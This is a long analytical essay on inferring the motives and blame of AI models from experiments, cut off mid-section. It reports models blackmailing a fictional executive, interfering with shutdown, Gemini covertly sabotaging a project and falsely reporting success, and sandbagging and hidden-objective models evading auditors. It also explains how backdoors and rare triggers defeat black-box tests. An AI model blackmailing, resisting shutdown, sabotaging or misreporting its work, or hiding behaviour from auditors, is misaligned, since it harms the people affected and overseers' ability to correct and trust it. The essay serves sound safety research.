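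A desire to survive can't explain GPT-4.1's results. It blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had a goal to protect and in none when only its own existence was at stake. Opus 4 blackmailed him almost as often without a goal to protect, which makes self-preservation a more natural explanation. But Anthropic found other reasoning in the runs where models faced only the threat of replacement. Some models doubted the assurance that the replacement would share their priorities, and others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspects that several motives were involved.

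In its written reasoning, Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" before recommending it, and Anthropic concluded that the models' harmful behavior came from deliberate strategy, not confusion. Such reasoning would be strong evidence against a human defendant who had written it down. It is weaker evidence here because the researchers had instructed every model to deliberate before acting, and a model writing the part of a ruthless AI would produce much the same deliberation.

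### When Opus 4 called the situation real

In one variation, Anthropic told Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and asked it to decide which before acting. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real (21.4% of 500 runs), and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in an evaluation (64.8%). Anthropic cautiously infers that its artificial scenarios may understate how badly models would behave in realistic ones.

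Asking the question also seems to have changed the model's conduct. Even if it blackmailed Kyle in every run where it reached no conclusion, its overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the 86% or more in the versions without the question. Its answers therefore may not reflect what it would have believed if it hadn't been asked. The researchers also didn't assign those answers at random, so becoming absorbed in the story could have led the model both to say that Kyle was real and to threaten him.

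Opus 4's pattern is at least the opposite of that of Mythos 5, which attacked people while calling them fake. If Opus 4 had been looking for an excuse, we would expect it to have blackmailed Kyle more often after deciding that he didn't exist.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Each of the main explanations predicts that a different change to the scenario should stop the blackmail.

| Explanation | What the model is doing | What should make it stop |
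| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown for its own sake | A credible promise that it will keep running |
| Assigned goal | Removing an obstacle to its task | A credible promise that the task will succeed without it |
| Role-play | Acting as it expects an AI like Alex to act | A different character |
| Following the story's cues | Using the affair because the plot seems to call for it | Less conspicuous clues and other ways out |
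| Ambiguous instructions | Guessing which instruction matters more to its user | A clear statement of priority |

Anthropic acknowledged the problem of story cues in 2025. The scenario placed all the important facts close together, which may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown early in a play should go off later.

By 2026, Anthropic's researchers thought that role-play explained much of the behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that agents use. They believe that the model treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related scenario, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet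 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude. A fixed desire to survive wouldn't depend on the AI's name. But the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so role-play can't be the whole explanation.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This fits the role-play explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of the name, because the training could just as easily have weakened a real desire to survive as improved a fictional character.

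In work on emotion concepts from April 2026, Anthropic intervened directly on a model's activations. Its researchers identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as fear and calm. According to The Decoder, the model they tested chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the pattern for despair raised this rate, and strengthening the one for calm lowered it. *Anthropic finds emotion patterns shape Claude's behaviour* (Tarre, 2026) explains that the findings don't show that the model feels anything. They do show that these patterns can influence its conduct. Anthropic never tested whether the signs of doubt in the PyPI case had such an influence. But the findings don't identify the motive, because despair would make blackmail more likely whether the model was an agent that feared its own end or was writing a character's lines.

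Other researchers have tried to isolate self-preservation by changing only the model's role. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether a new AI should replace the one in use. The model is sometimes the AI in use and sometimes the new one. The test detects bias when a model invents switching costs to avoid being replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would take over. The merits of the two systems stay the same, so a difference in quality can't explain the reversal. Role-play still can, because a model playing a part may argue for whichever side it is assigned.

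Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models also acted to keep other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either is right, some apparent self-preservation could be part of a broader habit of preventing shutdowns.

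### Newer models and a covert act of sabotage

Anthropic's newer models rarely resort to blackmail in the original scenario, so researchers have tested other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested twelve models in a simulated project at an AI company. The project team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the experiment found messages showing that it had already objected on welfare grounds and that the project leader had restricted its posting rights.

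Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it reasoned that its colleagues would restart a canceled job, so it had to "intervene subtly". It replaced the key data with zeros, reported that the run had been a success, and admitted the substitution only when the project leader asked specific questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission, but they told the team.

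Gemini's reasoning makes an ordinary mistake unlikely. Gemini predicted how its colleagues would respond, chose a method because they wouldn't notice it, and left the substitution out of its report. It is harder to tell whether the objection was its own. The researchers had written a history in which the agent had protested twice and lost, and the model may have been staying in character. Similarly, *Why did my model do that* traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to an attempt to stay consistent with past behavior that had been invented for it.

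Lynch and colleagues also found GPT-5.5 helping a fictional company founder hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors. The model never wrote that it was assisting a fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it recognized the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. That run establishes that the model could recognize the problem, but not that it did so when it helped.

### Testing a motive by rewording an instruction

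Two groups of researchers tested the role of ambiguous instructions in a simpler setting, where models worked through a series of math problems. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran the original experiments in 2025. Partway through the problems, the models saw a notice that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, kept working by interfering with the shutdown.

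In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and others built a similar setting and varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model counted as accepting the shutdown only if it went straight on to the next problem, so even a brief pause to look around was a failure. Without advance notice of a shutdown, it met this standard in only 7% of runs. When the instructions warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to comply, it did so in 84% of runs. When they added that compliance took precedence over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs.

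Compliance with shutdown stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, the condition in which a strong desire to survive should have been most visible. The model also always complied when the team moved the shutdown to after it had submitted its answers. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini. The team concluded that the models had been trying to finish the math and weren't sure which instruction mattered more.

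Palisade had less success with its own clarified instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that they reduced interference by o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 but often didn't eliminate it, even though one version said that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". *Existential Indifference* reports that resistance reached 97% in some of Palisade's tests despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own setting, found that it worked less well there too, and took this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. They may be, but "literally any other instruction" is hard to read as ambiguous, so a model that still interferes after reading it has some problem other than uncertainty about priorities.

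The two sides agreed about the motive. One of Palisade's researchers replied that the group had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and thought the models were mostly trying to complete their task. The researcher objected mainly to the method, because with so many possible prompts, a determined searcher can find wording that removes almost any behavior, and probably wording that produces it. So it matters how hard the researchers had to look. Palisade found the shutdown behavior in roughly the second setup it tried, whereas Anthropic had refined its blackmail scenario over many rounds. Google DeepMind had also adjusted its instructions after reading Gemini's reasoning, so it checked them on o3 and o4-mini.

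The same method has been useful in a test of deliberate underperformance, described in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*. In this test, a model learned that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent its deployment and lead to further training. DeepSeek R1 held its score down in about 60% of runs. But the instructions said the researchers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often took this to mean that they wanted a low score. Two separate attempts to clear up the misunderstanding reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. For o3, the rate fell from about 32% to zero.

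One of those attempts also labeled the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore. A model might take that label as an order not to act on the passage, and then the rewording did more than remove a misunderstanding. Google DeepMind's clarification has the same weakness, because saying that shutdown takes precedence both explains the user's wishes and gives a firmer command. A model with a mild preference for staying on and a strong habit of obedience would also comply every time. The team accepts that its results are compatible with such a preference, though they rule out, in that setting, one strong enough to override a clear order.

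### Intended effects and side effects

If the models interfered in order to finish the math, it is still unclear whether they intended to avoid being shut down. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, cite three conditions from Duff for acting with an intention: the agent wants an outcome, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They argue that none of these conditions requires planning, so an agent that acts from trained habit might also meet them. It is hard to establish what a model wants or believes, and harder to establish that it acted because of a belief.

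Computer scientists have tried to replace that word with a counterfactual, a claim about what the agent would have done if things had been different. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that the formal version of this definition can count agents as intending things they don't believe they can influence. Under their own basic definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

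In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 50, the loss of his garage at −20, and the loss of Alice's car at −5. Burning the garage is then worth 25 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0.

If he were guaranteed the payment whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth 50 and starting the fire only 25, so he would have no reason to start it. He therefore intended to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be worth −5 and he would still prefer to start the fire. The car's destruction is therefore a side effect, even though he was sure it would happen.

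Calling something a side effect doesn't excuse it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention, using this formula:

degree of blame = increase in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

The cost is what the better alternative would have required of the agent, such as effort or danger, and N sets how much weight this gets. If Bob thought the fire raised the chance of losing the car from 0 to 90%, and leaving the garage alone would have taken no effort, his degree of blame for losing the car is 0.9. Criminal law often treats a nearly certain side effect much like an intended one, as the discussion of the Florida State University shooting explains.

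Ward and colleagues' definition of intention covers means as well as ends. In their example, a robot resists being switched off before it has fetched some coffee. It would not need to resist if something else guaranteed that it would stay on, so it intends to stay on, although it places no value on its own survival. By the same definition, a model in the math experiments that interfered in order to finish its problems intended to keep running. Google DeepMind still classes the interference as an accident risk, meaning that neither the user nor the model intended harm. The team's results count against the idea that the model wanted to keep running for its own sake, and they leave it doubtful that the model knew its user would object.

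Agents often have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so Ward and colleagues allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, as long as no smaller set would make the alternative just as good. In *Why did my model do that*, removing only the ethical concerns from the document about surveillance lowered Kimi K2.5's rate of reporting wrongdoing from 65% to 35%, and the rate came close to zero only when the investigators removed several concerns at once. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no visible effect until other concerns were gone. An investigator who removed one possible motive at a time could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked several of them.

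*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) offers a numerical measure, the intention quotient, for examining an agent's conduct after a harm. It places the agent on a scale from the behavior least likely to produce an outcome to the behavior most likely to produce it. If the safest available driving would hit a pedestrian 10% of the time and the most dangerous 90%, a car that hits one 70% of the time scores (70 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 0.75. A high score is a good reason to investigate further, but it can't by itself distinguish an aim from a side effect, because Bob's fire would score as highly for destroying the car as for collecting the insurance.

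### The same behavior from opposite goals

All of these tests assume that the agent acts sensibly on its goals. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't justify this assumption.

Suppose a model facing shutdown can either send a threat or stay quiet, and it always sends the threat. One explanation is that it values threatening at 1 and silence at 0, and picks whatever it values most. Another is that it values threatening at −1 and silence at 0, and picks whatever it values least. More reruns can't show which of these opposite goals the model has, because reversing both the values and the method of choosing gives the same action in every situation. The model might also value nothing and send threats out of habit.

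Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't find the right explanation just by choosing the simplest, because the perverse explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. Adding a couple of minus signs to a program that describes one is enough to describe the other. Explanations that attribute no goals at all can be just as short. To choose among them, an observer has to assume something about how the agent goes wrong, and can't get that assumption from the behavior.

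Different combinations of values and reasoning can produce the same behavior, even setting aside the far-fetched case of a model that systematically chooses what it likes least. A model that cares about bystanders but loses track of them during a long task can produce the same transcript as one that never cared. Anthropic explains Mythos 5's behavior in a similar way, as the result of a principle against attacking real systems combined with a bias in deciding what was real. Someone who assumed the model reasoned better than that would have to attribute worse values to it to explain the same behavior.

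Ward and colleagues face the same difficulty. They prove that their behavioral test for intention agrees with the definition based on an agent's beliefs and values, but only if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it keeps choosing the best action as circumstances change. A model with a strong tendency to continue whatever it is doing isn't robustly optimal, so if it goes on threatening Kyle after a guarantee that it won't be shut down, survival may still have been its original aim.

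Jonathan Richens and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The observer asks the agent to make the door open either at most k times in 100 presses or more than k times, and watches which goal it pursues. The observer then repeats this with different values of k. If the agent switches goals at around k = 70, it is acting as if each press has about a 70% chance of working. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

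This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Richens and colleagues assume what the earlier paper treats as unknown. Their observer sets the agent's goals and knows that the agent is competent at achieving them, so behavior can then reveal something much like beliefs. In the blackmail experiments, the goal was in dispute. The proof also applies to a fully visible environment whose rules don't change, and a corporate inbox isn't that kind of environment. Even if an agent has a good model of the world, that doesn't show that it used the model on a particular occasion.

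Behavioral evidence can still narrow the possible explanations. Developers can check a model's competence in some areas by giving it thousands of tasks and counting how many it completes, without settling what it ultimately wants. The better it does when an instruction clearly sets the goal, the less plausible it is that general incompetence explains its other conduct. Specific biases could still explain that conduct, and the defense of a model like Mythos 5 would rely on them.

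### Prediction, inner causes and talking apes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this kind of uncertainty was no reason to stop attributing beliefs and desires. In theory, someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves from its circuits or program, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that to have beliefs is to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. A thermostat barely qualifies, because assuming that it believes the room is cold doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its wiring diagram.

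Dennett's approach would settle the dispute over motives by comparing how well each proposed motive predicts the models' behavior. "It wants to survive" predicts Opus 4's behavior well in the threat-only blackmail scenario, but it does badly for GPT-4.1 in the same scenario and for the models that accepted being wiped once their instructions were clear. "It wants to finish its assigned task" predicts more of the results in the math setting. On Dennett's view, no further fact inside the network could make the motive that predicts less well the true one.

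In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on more than behavior. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every sensible conversation of a given length. The machine would be indistinguishable from an intelligent speaker, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If so, identical behavior can have different inner causes, and whether a mind is at work depends on those causes. Defenders of behavioral tests reply that the table would be too large to fit in the universe, so any real system that converses well must use a more sophisticated method. But Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, because he was disputing the idea that intelligence consists in behavior.

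Kutasov and colleagues describe a much smaller version of Block's problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios. Someone who saw only the blackmail score would have thought Anthropic had solved the problem. Dennett could answer that a wider range of behavior exposed the difference without anyone looking inside the models. That answer works for judging what a model is generally like, but it helps less with a single harmful act. Blame for the act depends on what produced it, and two different causes might lead to the same behavior in every situation that investigators thought to test.

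Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, doubt that researchers have studied even behavior carefully enough. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", admirers believed she had coined a name for it. She may instead have been signing about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory, and describing behavior too readily in terms of human motives.

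The criticism applies to part of Anthropic's 2025 report, which quotes anecdotes from the models' reasoning and quickly concludes that models "calculated" and acted intentionally. But the study also ran each condition 100 times, included versions with no threat or conflict, and released its code so others could repeat the work. Ape researchers could not rerun Washoe's encounter with the swan from the same starting point. Safety researchers can also reply that a blackmail email does the same damage whatever its sender wanted. That is a good reason to prevent such emails, but it doesn't help decide whether the sender was at fault.

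The history of ape research also shows the risk of dismissing too much. In 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that a bonobo called Kanzi had correctly carried out about 72% of 660 spoken requests, most of them new to him, in tests designed to prevent him from picking up cues from the speaker. Nim had failed to form sentences, but that didn't show that apes understand nothing. Similarly, the shutdown experiments are good evidence against a strong survival drive in the models Google DeepMind tested, but a model still interfered with its own shutdown in order to finish its work.

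## The hidden-objective audit and whether good behavior proves innocence

In the blackmail and shutdown experiments, researchers could propose a motive and test it, but they couldn't check their conclusions against a known answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a case with a known answer by training a model to pursue a secret objective. They then had four teams who didn't know the objective investigate the model, a kind of exercise known as an auditing game.

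The objective concerned reward models, which developers use during training to score a chatbot's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a bias against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases when answering users, and to hide that it was doing so.

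A model that adds chocolate to a recipe out of habit writes the same recipe as one that adds it to please a grader. To find the objective, an auditor had to show why the model behaved oddly, and a court asks a similar question about purpose.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. So auditors can sometimes uncover a concealed aim, but four teams are too few to show how often. If every team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of a team's access from the effect of its skill. Even if access made no difference, the only team to fail would be the one with the least access a quarter of the time. The same people can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

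AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic gave them the same auditing game. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability and a search engine for the model's training data. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on a new one.

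The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognizable features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it helped only if its own training data included the fake Oxford documents, so it may have been an indirect way of searching those documents. In 2026 they gave newer agents an NLA, the tool that describes activations in English, trained only on ordinary text. These agents could win without seeing the model's training data. Typically, a winning agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

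In those runs, the model's behavior showed the habit, and its activations linked the habit to information it had learned. But the result depended on which layer the researchers read. Readings from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an investigator who used only that layer might have concluded that the model had odd preferences but no hidden objective. The researchers had also changed their automated grader to give more credit for evidence from activations, although they checked its judgments against their own on 22 reports.

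Access to more of the training data didn't always help. Agents that could search only the first stage of training, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access assumed the problem had arisen in a later stage and mostly searched there.

### When outputs were the better evidence

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a broader comparison because it includes 56 models with hidden behaviors. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

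| What the agent could use, besides conversation | Evidence | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Many fragments of raw text for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's side | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the agent's helper has written | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Outputs | 30.9% |
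| Answers given while researchers push the activations toward honesty | Activations and outputs | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods used only outputs, though not the outputs an ordinary user would see. For example, some models gave nothing but praise to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent made such a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. This exposed the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. None of the activation tools helped.

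In all three methods, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the success rate fell to about 35%, the same as for conversation alone. The gain therefore came from using the techniques more thoroughly. An investigator who finds nothing after trying a few questions has learned little.

Activation tools helped with some of the easier models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they slightly hurt performance on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, average success across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The activations may still have contained the relevant information. For example, one model cheated on programming tests, and its activations showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

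A more serious limitation for questions of fault is that AuditBench measures how often investigators miss a hidden behavior, but not how often they would accuse an innocent model. Every model in it has a hidden behavior, and an agent that lists ten suspected behaviors isn't penalized if nine are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues did find that models whose activations they had pushed toward honesty often admitted to misconduct they weren't inclined to commit. A court that accepted such an admission would be relying on a false confession that the investigators had produced.

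Other comparisons also favor examining outputs, with qualifications. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Making a model continue from words like "My secret is:" revealed the fact more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Tools that read the model's activations helped less, partly because the secret need not appear in the activations when a model refuses to answer. Those tools performed unrealistically well in an earlier draft because two of the models had been trained on so little unrelated text that traces of the secret appeared throughout their activations.

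*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a trained add-on that makes a model report behaviors it has learned. The add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool that used activations. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58% for their best method, so the add-on's lead may be very small.

### Auditors who accused the innocent

AISI ran an auditing game that did include innocent models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. After up to 160 hours between them, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

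Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked unintentional. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, for example, it answered 8 instead of 11. Two of the innocent models had distracting quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the auditors had been given as a trustworthy reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging. They probably overstated their confidence, but they still accused a model that behaved just like the one they trusted.

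Probes of the models' activations would have improved the predictions somewhat, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. In a second phase, the auditors were allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct example restored Cedar's full performance and exposed it. But training sometimes improved innocent models too, and the auditors got two of the five right.

Sabotage is much easier to find when the model isn't hiding it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign models. A human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 automated test conversations. The automated summary alone exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was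 lost when the software summarized and averaged them. In one transcript, a model wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". A good average score therefore doesn't rule out a near-admission of sabotage in an individual transcript.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. It will then get through n runs without misbehaving with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

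p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model completes 300 test runs without misconduct, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of misconduct under those conditions is below about 1%. The record is good evidence against frequent misconduct, since a model that misbehaved 5% of the time would pass such a test about once in five million attempts. But a rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 incidents in a million tasks. To rule out any rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million clean runs.

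Claude Opus 5.5 has a record of this size from AISI's simulated hacking exercises, but it covers only 100 different exercises. If the model's behavior depended entirely on the exercise, repeating each one would add no information, and the upper limit would be about 3% instead of 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers models whose behavior depends on a trigger that is rare in tests but common in real use. The number of times testers can expect to encounter the trigger is the number of tests multiplied by the trigger's frequency in them. Unless that number is large, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk for every such model.

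For example, a model might misbehave whenever it receives a certain kind of request, which appears in one test in 1,000 but in one real task in 20. If testers ran 300 tests, the model would have about a 74% chance of passing them all. It would then misbehave in 5% of real tasks, five times the limit the testers had calculated.

Srivastava's result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary models have such triggers. But a trigger can be as ordinary as the topic of a question. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs mostly harmed work related to Anthropic, so an auditor who tested them only on unrelated questions would have found little wrong.

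*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) sets out conditions under which behavior can't reveal that a model is underperforming. It recommends that evaluators either draw finer distinctions among what they observe or add a source of information that the model doesn't control; repeating the same test does neither.

Once a model has caused harm, its otherwise clean record is even weaker evidence about fault. Investigators already know that it can cause such harm, and they want to know why it did on that occasion. A low rate of misconduct is compatible with either a rare accident or a deliberate act under rare conditions.

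### Reporting that nothing was found

AISI's case study of research assistants shows how to word a negative result. Souly and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 chances to sabotage safety research in a simulated AI lab. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs. The researchers read some of the flagged runs and judged them all to be false alarms, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing less than its best. They thought the models had probably misunderstood the scenarios, but they could not "completely rule out" sabotage.

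In their abstract, Souly and colleagues reported "no confirmed instances of research sabotage". Readers can infer from "confirmed" that there were suspicious cases and that someone had to judge them. The researchers left the word out of the executive summary and UK AISI's blog post about the study, *Investigating models for misalignment*. Both report "no instances" of sabotage, which is a stronger claim than a partial review can support.

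The blog post does include another important qualification, that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success. Readers would also need to know that the researchers could see the full written reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so GPT-5's clean result rests on less evidence. Two of the Claude models also often openly refused to do the research. A refusal reveals little about whether the model would have sabotaged the work had it accepted, so including refusals in the total makes the record look stronger than it is.

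A careful report would therefore say something like: "Reviewers did not confirm any sabotage in the runs they read. The tests covered only these tasks and could have missed a model that sabotages work when it expects not to be caught." It would also give the number of runs in which the model accepted the task.

Similarly, a jury that acquits a defendant has decided that the prosecution didn't prove its case, not that the defendant is innocent. The presumption of innocence protects people from punishment for what nobody can prove. A company deciding whether to release a model has no comparable reason to presume the model innocent.

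### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers have shown that even extensive testing can't prove a model free of backdoors, which are mechanisms that change a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

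The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers auditors who can only submit inputs and see outputs. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Roughly, the altered model checks whether an input carries a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce, so an auditor would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

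The second theorem covers auditors who can inspect the whole model and its training data. For some simple learning methods, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor even from these auditors by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

Neither theorem is evidence that ordinary models contain such backdoors, which someone has to plant deliberately. The second theorem has been proved only for simple methods, not for the networks behind modern chatbots, and an auditor with unlimited computing power could defeat either kind of backdoor. But if the trainer might be dishonest, the theorems show that no practical amount of questioning can prove that a classifier has no backdoor. The bank could ask for proof that the company had carried out the training correctly, or add random noise to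 each application to disrupt the signal, but both remedies have limits. A little further training won't necessarily help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

If someone used such a backdoor, the model's conduct might look deliberate because its decision would change for exactly the applicants the backdoor was meant for. The person who planted the backdoor would have intended the fraud, but the loan system wouldn't need to understand the fraud at all.

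### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and read outputs. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend heavily on which ones an auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also can't tell whether a good answer came from the model itself or from a filter added to it.

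"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for auditors to have white-box access, which includes seeing the model's activations and being able to train it further. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and tested the system, including its training data. To protect trade secrets, auditors could run their tests on the company's computers without being able to copy the model.

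Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. It argued that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating black-box access as the necessary minimum and asking when auditors need more. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show what the system does.

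The later experiments support parts of both positions. On AuditBench, activation tools helped an agent less than a better way to question the model did, so access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit. But several of the best questioning methods required auditors to write part of the model's answer or have it speak as the user, which a company might not let outsiders do. In the sandbagging game, the most effective method was further training, which requires the deeper access that Casper and colleagues want.

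Training records can also show how a model came to behave as it does, which AISI couldn't establish in the GitHub case. In the hidden-objective game, an auditor who found the fake Oxford documents had evidence of why the model flattered its graders and evidence that people had taught it to.

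## Hiring models and proof by changing one fact

Many employers use software to sort job applications, and some of it now runs on language models. An auditor who suspects such a model of racial bias can test for it without uncovering a hidden objective, by submitting the same application under two different names and checking whether the decision changes.

Researchers first ran this kind of test on human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. An employer would have noticed two identical résumés, so the researchers assigned names at random to different résumés and compared averages. A model starts afresh on each run, so researchers can give it the same application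 under both names.

### A worked example

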